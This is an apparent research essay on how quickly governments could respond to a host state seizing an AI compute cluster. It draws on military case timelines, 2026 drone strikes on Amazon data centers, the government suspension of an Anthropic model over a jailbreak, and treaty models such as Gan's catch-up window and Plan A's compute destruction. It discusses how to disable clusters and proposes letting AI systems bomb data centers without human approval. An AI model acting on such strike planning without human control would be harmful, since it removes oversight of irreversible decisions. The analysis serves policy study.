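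The United States joined in nine days later, on June 22 Iranian time. On June 19, President Trump had given himself up to two weeks to decide. American bombers flew about 18 hours from Missouri to hit Fordo and Natanz, and a submarine fired missiles at Isfahan. The attack on all three sites took about 25 minutes.

Years of earlier work made this speed possible. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told reporters afterward that two officers had studied the Fordo plant for more than 15 years. They had concluded early on that no existing American bomb could destroy it, and helped develop one that might. Israel had also spent the nine days before the American raid attacking Iran's air defenses.

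The war of 2026 is a good measure of how long the acting stage takes by itself. Trump ordered the attack at 20:38 UTC on February 27, and the first strikes came about ten hours later. The ships and aircraft were already within range.

### The strikes on Amazon's data centers

Iran's retaliation hit data centers belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. AWS divides each region into availability zones, separate data centers that can take over for one another if one fails.

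AWS put the first impact at about 4:30 a.m. Pacific time on March 1, according to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. The American and Israeli attack had begun roughly 30 hours earlier. By the end of the next day, AWS had confirmed that drones had struck two of its facilities in the UAE and that another drone had landed near a third facility, in Bahrain, and damaged it (Fortune, 2026).

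The drones started a fire at the first site, and the fire department shut off the main power and the generators while it fought the fire. Water from the firefighting then caused further damage at some facilities. Christian (2026) explains in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* that load sharing between the three zones in the UAE broke down because two were out of action at once. Banks, payment companies and a ride-hailing service had outages.

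AWS kept lengthening its repair estimate. It first estimated several hours and soon changed that to at least a day. In an internal memo that Kantrowitz (2026) obtained at the start of April, AWS described one zone in each country as "hard down" and expected both to stay unavailable for an extended period. On April 30 the company told customers that restoration would take several months, according to Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months* (2026).

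On September 15, after 198 days, AWS announced that it could not restore the Bahrain region or one of the UAE zones and was replacing the damaged infrastructure. It was still trying to recover the other affected UAE zone (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). Arab News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centers* (2026) reports the loss of several sites in Bahrain and one in the UAE.

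A few drones thus put a data center out of use for more than six months, but a host might well repair one faster. The memo told AWS employees to give both regions low priority, and few companies would hurry to rebuild in a war zone. Iran also attacked the Bahrain site again in July, after a ceasefire had collapsed. Iranian state media claimed that cruise missiles had "destroyed" it, but Tom's Hardware could not confirm this (*Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles*, 2026). The September figure for Bahrain therefore reflects the July attack as well as the damage done in March.

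The July attack had no apparent effect on Amazon's customers, who had already moved elsewhere. Most had restored their systems from backups or copied the data they could still reach. A host could do the same with model weights.

These were ordinary cloud facilities, and AWS has not disclosed how many of their chips survived. An AI training cluster is probably at least as easy to disable, because it packs so much computing into one place. Brookings notes that an attacker can take a large cluster offline by hitting its cooling systems, transformers or generators. The host would still have most of the chips, and chips like the H100 are small enough to move, but it would need another building with enough power and cooling. xAI took 122 days to fit out an empty factory for 100,000 chips. Just Security estimates that a new 100-megawatt data center in the UAE took about 22 months to connect before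 the war.

Air defenses gave the Amazon sites only limited protection. In the opening days, Iran fired 165 ballistic missiles, two cruise missiles and more than 540 drones at the UAE, according to the Emirati military. The UAE has modern American missile defenses, but at least two drones still reached Amazon's buildings. Brookings lists reinforced construction, underground sites and jamming as possible protection, but doubts they would reliably stop a long campaign by swarms of cheap drones.

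### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models

Governments can act against a domestic company without weapons. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the public version of a model called Mythos 5, on June 9, 2026. Amazon researchers found a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, and told Anthropic. According to Fortune (2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought up the jailbreak on June 11 during a White House call on another subject and spoke to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent the same day.

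Officials spent hours the next morning trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. At 1 p.m. they gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, according to an Anthropic source quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The models were still up when the deadline passed. Anthropic received a formal export-control directive at 5:21 p.m. and then began cutting off every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

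The directive barred only foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic suspended the models for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The White House had issued a binding order about a day after first hearing of the problem.

The government reversed itself almost as completely. It let selected organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report them and work with officials on future releases. Customers regained access on July 1. According to *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026), the Commerce Department kept the right to bring the controls back.

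People disagree about whether the danger justified the order. Anthropic called the exposed flaws minor and said that other public models could find them too. Gold recounts in *AI regulation is a mess, and Anthropic is caught in the crosshairs* that Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook who had seen the research, thought the reaction excessive, while David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, defended it. The Commerce Department could undo its order after 18 days, but a government that bombed a data center on equally thin evidence could not reverse the damage.

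A host state has the same kind of power over a company on its soil, so it could complete a seizure in an afternoon. The other governments could use the same power to take over clusters in their own countries. But the American order only switched off a service, which is easier than putting a cluster to work for the state. Anthropic kept its weights, chips and engineers throughout. A government that wanted to run the models itself would need those engineers to cooperate. Copying the June directive, which also shut out Anthropic's foreign employees, might make that harder.

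| Case | Noticing | Deciding | Acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuwait, 1990–91 | Hours | 119 days to UN authorization | 49 more days to the first bombs |
| Osirak, 1981 | Public sale | About 5 years to cabinet approval | 7 months to the raid |
| Israel's attack on Iran, 2025 | Public enrichment | About 3½ years to the order to prepare | 7 months to the first strikes |
| American attack on Iran, 2026 | No clear starting point | No clear starting point | 10 hours from the order |
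| Anthropic's models, 2026 | 2 days from release to the White House | About 1 day | Hours |

The dividing lines are approximate. For Osirak and for Iran in 2025, governments were still debating whether to attack during the months classified in the table as acting.

### Disabling, destroying, retaking and taking over

Once a government decides to respond, its options differ greatly in speed. The quickest is to cut the host off from outside help. Suppliers can stop sending parts, companies can close the host's accounts within hours, and governments can call their citizens home. A workforce report cited by Just Security estimated that only about 15 percent of the UAE's AI specialists were educated there, which suggests that a host may rely heavily on people from abroad. Soldiers could stop foreign engineers from leaving but could not easily make them work well. These measures would not quickly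 stop a model that was already running.

Disabling the site from the air takes hours if the attacker has drones, missiles or aircraft in range and has already chosen its targets. If it has to move forces first, it needs days or weeks. Cutting the power lines may not stop the site for long if it has its own generators. Destroying the chips takes more accurate weapons and probably repeated attacks, since the host can repair transformers and spread the surviving servers among other buildings. A host with strong air defenses could delay either kind of attack, and if the cluster is deep underground, the attacker might have no bomb that can destroy it.

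Retaking the site takes much longer if an army means to hold it. The coalition needed 210 days to recover Kuwait from Iraq. A raid can be quicker. In 1976, Israeli commandos freed hostages at Entebbe airport in Uganda within a week of the hijacking and flew them out after less than two hours on the ground. In that time, raiders could wreck a data center or perhaps rescue its staff, but they could not carry off half a million chips, and the host might have copied the weights before the raid.

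Governments can take over clusters on their own soil regardless of what the host's army does, unless that army attacks them at home. The June order suggests the legal step can take a day. Getting the clusters to do useful military work might take days or weeks if the companies cooperate, though no one has measured this in an actual case.

| Response | Likely time after a decision | Could the host's forces prevent it? |
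|---|---|---|
| Cutting off services, parts and staff | Hours to days | Only by holding the staff |
| Disabling the site from the air | Hours with forces in range, otherwise days or weeks | Sometimes, with strong air defenses |
| Destroying most of the chips | Days to weeks | Sometimes, and more easily if the site is underground |
| Raiding the site | Days to weeks | Often |
| Retaking and holding the site | Months | Often |
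| Taking over clusters at home | A day to take control, perhaps weeks to put them to work | No, short of attacking another country |

These times are judgments based on a handful of cases, and they assume the state has already decided to act. In Kuwait and in the Israeli attacks, the political decision took longer than any other step.

### Why these cases may mislead

Most of the military operations above took months or years to plan. Governments could also prepare for the seizure of a shared cluster, since they would know its location from the day it opened. But rehearsing the bombing of a partner's territory would be awkward, and plans go out of date as a site grows.

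The American-led and Israeli attacks timed above were all against Iraq or Iran, neither of which was a great power or could retaliate with a nuclear strike. If the host were China, Russia or the United States, other governments would have to weigh the risk of nuclear retaliation before using any kind of force, and they might never agree to use it. The shorter times in the table would then apply only to cutting the host off and taking over clusters at home.

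The record also contains only governments that responded, so an average taken from it would make states look faster than they are. It omits cases like North Korea's expulsion of nuclear inspectors in December 2002. Other countries knew at once where the plutonium was, but none attacked before North Korea had separated it.

Russian troops attacked the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine on the night of March 3, 2022, and captured it, while a security camera broadcast the fighting live. Other governments condemned the attack within hours, but none sent forces to retake the plant. The first IAEA team to visit after the capture arrived on September 1, six months later. Governments had less cause for alarm than they would have had over a bomb factory, because the plant made electricity and Russia already had thousands of nuclear warheads.

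## Models and treaty designs that set a response time

Governments have taken anywhere from a day to several years to answer a threat, and a treaty can do little to make them decide faster. But it can be designed to give them more time by keeping every member some distance from a dangerous capability. The consultants of 1946 proposed doing this with small stockpiles and denatured fuel. Several writers have proposed something similar for AI, and the economist Li Gan of Texas A&M University has calculated how the available time would change over the life of an agreement.

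### How long a follower takes to catch up

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) considers two countries that agree to stop improving their AI. The follower, six months behind the leader, then secretly resumes work while the leader keeps to the agreement.

The follower advances in two ways. Its own research adds a fixed amount of progress a month, *a*. It also absorbs ideas from the leader, which Gan calls diffusion, and this closes a fixed share, *δ*, of the remaining gap each month. If the gap is *G*, it therefore shrinks each month by

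a + δG.

Diffusion does most of the work at first. As the gap narrows, there is less left to copy, and the follower has to rely on its own slower research. The time until the gap closes is

T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG₀/a),

where G₀ is the gap at the start. Suppose diffusion closes 13.2 percent of the gap each month and initially contributes 3.9 times as much as the follower's own research. Then T is ln(4.9)/0.132, or about 12 months. At its starting speed the follower would have closed the gap in six months, so the fading of diffusion doubles the time.

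The 12-month catch-up time is an assumption. Gan took it and the six-month lead from estimates by the AI Futures Project, then chose values of *a* and *δ* to fit them.

### Why the time runs down

In the full model, the follower's research also speeds up as it gets more chips. Gan assumes that the stock of chips keeps doubling every six months during the pause. The gap between the two countries appears unchanged because neither country's AI improves, but a follower that starts cheating later has more computing power.

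| Months into the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up | Slowest average detection that still deters cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 31 months |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 27 months |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 22 months |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 19 months |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 15 months |

The leader responds by restarting its own AI development, much as governments might answer a seizure by taking over clusters at home. It keeps its lead if

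detection delay + time to restart < catch-up time.

Gan subtracts the restart time from the catch-up time and calls the remainder the response window. This is the timing test from 1946, with decision time included in the restart time. In the main example, restarting takes no time, so the window equals the catch-up time.

A fixed detection deadline for inspectors would become too slow as the window shrank. A requirement to detect any violation within a year would be just fast enough on the first day of the pause, but a follower that began cheating in month 12 would catch up in 8.6 months. Inspectors who discovered the cheating after ten months would have met their deadline, but the follower would already have caught up.

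The last column of the table comes from the condition for deterrence. Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the agreement, 3.2 if it cheats and nobody responds in time, and 1.0 if both race. Inspectors detect cheating at an average rate of *m* times a month, so the chance that they miss it throughout a window of *w* months is e^(−mw). Cheating doesn't pay if

3.2 × e^(−mw) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw)) ≤ 2.5,

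which means that *mw* must be at least 0.383. The inspectors then have a 32 percent chance of catching a violation in time. That is enough to make cheating a bad bet, but a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time.

A shorter window requires faster detection, which costs more. Each country gains 1.5 more from keeping the agreement than from racing. At the monitoring cost Gan assumes, spending 1.5 gives at most 0.0556 detections a month, or one every 18 months on average. Dividing 0.383 by 0.0556 gives a critical window of 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time falls to that level 18.9 months into the pause. After that, deterring the follower would cost more than either country gains from the agreement.

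That date depends heavily on the inputs. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation lasts until month 31.8, but if it costs twice as much, cooperation can't begin. The limit comes in month 10.9 if restarting takes two months, or if chips double every three months instead of six. If both countries also promise to do the same safety research, and can check that they have, the limit moves back to month 25.5.

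Gan describes these inputs as illustrative and says there is no evidence to guide estimates of how much each country values survival or strategic control. The 18.9-month figure is therefore not a forecast of how long a treaty would last. The downward trend is more reliable because it requires only that chips keep accumulating while the AI models stay frozen.

### What an open seizure would change

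Gan's follower cheats in secret, but an open seizure would be detected almost immediately, so other governments would have the whole catch-up time to decide and restart. They also would not need expensive monitoring to deter the host. If the host believed they would respond, it could expect a payoff of 1.0 from a race instead of 2.5 from cooperation.

Two years into Gan's pause, the other governments would have 5.7 months to respond. That is slightly longer than the 168 days between Iraq's invasion of Kuwait and the first coalition bombing, but these governments could respond by restarting their own AI development, which doesn't require moving an army.

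Seizing a large cluster would shorten the time, however. The follower in Gan's model is weak, and 1.7 percent of the leader's computing power could support its research effort. A follower with as much computing power as the leader, but six months behind and without help from diffusion, would need 4.4 months to catch up at the start of the pause, 2.4 months after one year of pause, and 1.2 months after two. A host that captured one of the leader's main clusters could go from resembling the weak follower to resembling the one with equal computing power in a day.

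If the cluster also held the leader's model, the host would have no gap to close, and the time available would depend on how large a lead was decisive. Gan calculates this time for two countries with equal computing power and equally good AI. If a decisive lead takes as much progress as a developer makes in its first 12 months at full speed, the time available is 12 months at the start of a pause, 7.0 months after one year of pause and 3.9 months after two. If it takes six months' worth of progress, the time available after two years is 1.7 months.

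A follower that overtakes the leader may also fail to stay ahead. In the main example, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the frozen leader after a year. But even if the leader waits until the pause ends on schedule in month 36, it is still the first to reach the final milestone, AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6. Being overtaken is a disaster for the leader only if the follower can do something decisive with its temporary lead.

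The leader must also be willing to restart. Gan recalculated the example with the much higher risks in the AI Futures Project's scenario, where a race that begins at the start of the pause has an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. At that risk, the leader would prefer to let the follower go ahead. Its threat to restart becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research, and the countries can sustain cooperation only from then until month 10.4. A government could therefore detect a seizure immediately and have months to respond, but still judge that responding would be worse than doing nothing.

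### What a late start costs

Suppose two countries have the same AI model and equally large clusters. One seizes the cluster on its soil and starts using it to develop superintelligence. The other spends a day issuing a legal order and 13 more setting up its own cluster for the same task, so it starts 14 days after the first country.

If the work takes a year, a 14-day delay loses the rival about 4 percent of that time. But the same work could take only about 15 days in 2033 if governments had let chips accumulate during a pause, based on Davidson's estimate of how much more computing would speed up an intelligence explosion. A 14-day delay would then use up nearly all of the rival's time.

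| Rival's delay | Share of a one-year race | Share of a 15-day race |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.3% | 7% |
| 3 days | 0.8% | 20% |
| 14 days | 4% | 93% |
| 30 days | 8% | The race is over |

These shares of time understate the loss, because progress is fastest at the end. In Gan's scenario, AI development at full speed takes 18 months, and about half the gain in capability comes in the last three. If progress in the one-year race followed the same curve, a rival 4 percent behind in time would have made only about 80 percent of the capability gain when the host finished.

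A one-day delay in the 15-day race is about as damaging as a 24-day delay in the one-year race. Governments that wanted to rely on matching clusters at home would need to have legal orders, staff and software ready before a seizure, because 15 days would not leave enough time to start preparing afterward.

### Plan A's exposed data centers

Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026 as a recommendation and not a forecast, would let chips accumulate in this way and is meant to guard against the short race that could follow. The project estimates a 5 to 20 percent chance that governments will adopt it or something like it.

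Under the plan described in *Introducing Plan A*, the United States and China would jointly control the supply of new AI chips and locate the existing ones. All of the chips would go to secure data centers that both countries could audit.

If the agreement broke down, each country could eliminate the other's new chips, an arrangement the plan calls mutually assured compute destruction. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project described two ways to do this in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded in late July. In one, new chips would run only as long as they kept receiving a code from the rival country. In the other, each country would build its new data centers abroad, within its rival's reach. For example, the American ones might be in Mongolia and the Chinese ones in Canada.

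Kokotajlo recommends using both. China could take or destroy a site in Mongolia without firing missiles at Virginia, which he thinks would make a world war less likely. If a rival were about to seize a site, he expects the site's staff would destroy the chips. Either way, the two countries would return to roughly the computing power they had before the deal.

The 1946 plan put matching plants on each major power's own soil, but Plan A puts data centers on foreign soil, where the rival can get rid of them. Plan A also offers some protection against seizure by the host country. If Mongolia seized an American site, China could stop sending the code, and the chips would not run.

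### Three objections to Plan A

In the Forethought essay where he estimated the speedup, Davidson also asks whether governments could detect a violation and destroy the chips in time, and whether they would be willing to act soon enough.

His first objection is that detection may come too late. If an intelligence explosion takes two weeks or less and others notice it only after several days, the country that broke the deal could already have finished, or moved its best models elsewhere and kept a lead that destroying its data centers would not remove.

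Kokotajlo replies that research data centers would publish logs of their activity in real time, and rival companies and governments would read them, so nobody would have to wait for an inspection. He contrasts this with auditors who visit once a month and leave the developer unwatched between visits.

Even with live logs, people might disagree about what the logs showed. A critic of the AI Futures Project's plan compared it with nuclear deterrence, in which radar gives a fairly clear sign of a missile launch. The sign of a dangerous AI project might instead be an agreement reached by a panel of quarreling experts. Kokotajlo accepts much of this. He told 80,000 Hours that his greatest worry is regulators approving something dangerous by mistake.

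Davidson's second objection is that destroying the chips could also take days, especially if their owner was ready to defend them. He suggests barring each country's armed forces from the area around its data centers and from the region around the country that hosts them.

That becomes harder when more than two countries are involved. If Europe reached the frontier, the United States could presumably destroy some of its data centers and China could destroy others. The United States would have to trust China to destroy the sites that only China could reach. If China and Europe broke the agreement together, the United States could not stop them.

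Davidson worries most about whether a government would choose to destroy the chips at all. The fear of retaliation that stops a country from striking first under nuclear deterrence would, in Plan A, stop it from enforcing the agreement. If the United States broke the deal and China responded by destroying the American data centers, China would expect to lose its own. If China joined the race instead, both countries would keep theirs.

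China would also end up weaker relative to America. Plan A lets countries store chips equal to their pre-deal holdings where rivals can't reach them. By Davidson's figures for 2040, destroying all other chips would reduce China's computing power from about half of America's to a tenth. The two countries would also have to destroy each other's chip factories and robots, or the one that broke the deal could soon rebuild. By then, those factories and robots would make up most of the physical economy, and a few days of hesitation could decide the outcome.

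Kokotajlo says the high cost of destroying chips is deliberate, because if it were cheap, governments would threaten to do it over tariffs. He wants the threat to be believable only when the alternative is even worse, such as a rival about to gain complete dominance, and would leave lesser disputes to ordinary diplomacy. He concedes that a country might announce it had found a safe way to build superintelligence, and that the others, half convinced, might let it proceed. He argues this would still be less dangerous than the present race, because everyone would have had years to examine the evidence.

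The critic also objected that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes short of destruction, which would make governments reluctant to sign it. One of the plan's authors replied that they had debated how much structure to include, and that even case-by-case bargaining would be better than the present situation.

Davidson proposes having highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centers when they detect a violation, without waiting for human approval. This would remove human hesitation, but a false alarm could wreck two economies before anyone checked it.

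The detection objection is much weaker if a host sends soldiers into a data center, since that is closer to a missile launch than to a suspicious log entry in how easily it can be detected. Governments would still have to choose a response. They were slow to decide over Kuwait and Iran, even though none of them expected to lose most of its own economy by acting.

Davidson leans toward a different kind of pause, in which governments would stop building chips and chip factories and let AI improve slowly through better software. In Gan's model, this would stop the follower's catch-up time from falling, because it falls only when chips accumulate. One drawback is that new software leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does. Another is that AI whose reasoning people can read is probably easier to build by adding computing power than by improving software. Kokotajlo called the idea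 a very reasonable alternative.

Kokotajlo also argued that people who fear secret projects should fear open ones more. If a hidden cluster with 100,000 chips could reach superintelligence in two years, the largest developers could probably do it in a few months. But if progress depends so heavily on chips that even the largest developers need years, a small secret project poses little threat. By the same reasoning, the size of a seized cluster matters most when chips are the main constraint. If better software can make up for a shortage of chips, the host may have been able to reach superintelligence quickly even before the seizure.

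### Agreements that fix the interval in advance

Other proposals choose an interval first, as the negotiators did with Iran, or try to lengthen it by removing the equipment.

| Proposal | Time it provides | Assumption about speed |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout target for AI | 2–3 years | AI progress accelerates, and estimates may be too long by a factor of three |
| Notice before leaving a treaty | 4 months | Building a data center takes a rival at least that long |
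| Limit on training, with chips left in place | No set time | A breakout may be quick, so enforcement has to be ready |
| Removal of chips and the chip industry | Perhaps a decade or more | Rebuilding the industry is the slowest step |
| Deterrence by sabotage | No set time | Rivals can see a dangerous project and disrupt it before it succeeds |

A September 2026 proposal modeled on the 2015 Iran agreement sets a breakout target of two to three years. That is how long a skilled and well-funded team should need to develop dangerous AI, starting from the best permitted AI. The proposal defines AI as dangerous if it can improve itself without human help or can help someone carry out a biological attack.

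Nobody can calculate this interval the way Iran's negotiators calculated theirs, because nobody knows how much work remains or how much each advance would speed up the next. The proposal therefore includes a wide margin for error. Under the proposal, an estimate of three years that turned out to be one would be acceptable, but an estimate of one year that turned out to be four months would not. The minimum is one year because governments and other institutions are slow, and many hold their most important meetings annually.

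The author thought that the leading developers were already one to two years from AI that improves itself, so an agreement would have to undo some progress. The author suggested deleting at least GPT-6, Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1. But anyone can keep a copy of an open-weight model, and the author estimated that the best of these were six to eight months behind the leading models. Adding that lag to the one to two years gives 18 to 32 months, so deleting models might not be enough to reach even the lower end of the target.

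Limits on chips would have to provide the rest of the breakout time. In one hypothetical example, allowing GPT-6 might leave the same breakout time as allowing the weaker Fable 5 with twice as many chips. If someone leaked a better training method, the authority in charge could lower the limits again.

A shared cluster would complicate this calculation, because a limit on each country's chips would give a false sense of safety if the host country could add half a million more by sending in soldiers. Negotiators would have to calculate breakout time from what the host would have after a seizure, including any model weights on the site.

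### Four months' notice

Finke proposes four months' notice for a country that lawfully withdraws from an agreement capping the computing power used to train any one model. A member could withdraw after extraordinary events, typically when a country outside the agreement had acquired enough chips for a training run at the cap and was starting to build a data center. Members would need time to stay ahead of that country, and the fastest construction of such a data center took about four months.

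Four months is a fairly short notice period for a treaty. Finke cites a study of 86 international agreements in which it would fall at the 28th percentile. The Biological Weapons Convention requires three months' notice, the Paris climate agreement requires a year, and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required two years.

Finke assumes that members can't switch off one another's AI development and that they comply mainly to protect their reputations. Finke also assumes that construction won't get faster. If it does, the same notice period will give the other members less protection.

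Finke's four-month interval depends on the host having to build a data center, and a host that seizes an existing one skips that step. The host would also be unlikely to give notice. If it had no usable model, other governments could still respond while it trained one, which took xAI about five and a half months. If it captured the weights of a leading model, the interval would offer no protection.

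### Removing models or chips

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requiring approval for those between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. No one could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. Large clusters could continue to run existing AI models under inspection.

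At 40 percent utilization, 16 H100s would need almost five years to reach the upper limit, while 500,000 would need about 83 minutes. Inspectors would therefore have plenty of time to find a small hidden cluster, but a host that expelled them from a large one could exceed the limit the same day. That alone would not give the host a frontier model, because a training run the size of Grok 4's is 500 times larger than the limit.

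Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the breakout time might be too short if the chips still exist. They estimate that rebuilding might take a decade or more if countries instead dismantled the existing chips and the industry that makes them. That is the longest interval in any of these proposals, and dismantling comes close to the 1946 idea of leaving nothing dangerous to seize.

They nevertheless keep the chips, because people could go on using today's AI and governments would be more likely to agree. They expect good monitoring and a firm will to enforce the agreement to make up for the shorter breakout time. Their inspection system would detect secret violations but not prevent open ones, for which they rely on diplomacy, sanctions and, if necessary, stronger measures to disrupt the work. The outcome of a seizure would therefore depend on how quickly governments agreed to use these measures.

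Removing chips would also delay a country less if software research continued. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of AI falls to a third each year. At that rate, after two years a country would need only one ninth as many chips to reach the same level. They would therefore restrict some AI research as well as hardware.

In their 2025 research agenda, Barnett and Scher leave open how long the breakout time should be. They also ask how long various countries would need to make an H100-class chip or build a secret data center, and how governments could extend the breakout time, for example by dismantling the chip supply chain.

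### Deterrence by sabotage

Countries could also, without an agreement, threaten to sabotage any project that seemed about to give a rival dominance. Some strategists call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. The sabotage might range from secretly spoiling a training run to bombing a data center. Supporters say AI projects are so easy to disrupt that the major powers already deter one another this way. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* classes Plan A's compute destruction as a version of MAIM, though Plan A would arrange the means of destruction by treaty.

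This kind of deterrence sets no deadline. It works only if rivals can see how far a project has come and can stop it before it succeeds. Barnett and Scher think both are probably true as long as frontier training needs many thousands of chips, but they warn that this could change. Security would also have to be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing the models but weak enough to let rival governments watch and interfere. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war under such an arrangement as high.

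If a seized cluster holds no trained model, rivals may have months to ruin a training run, and the host loses the most time if they ruin it near the end. If the host has captured a working model, rivals would instead have to shut down the cluster itself within hours to stop the host from copying the weights.
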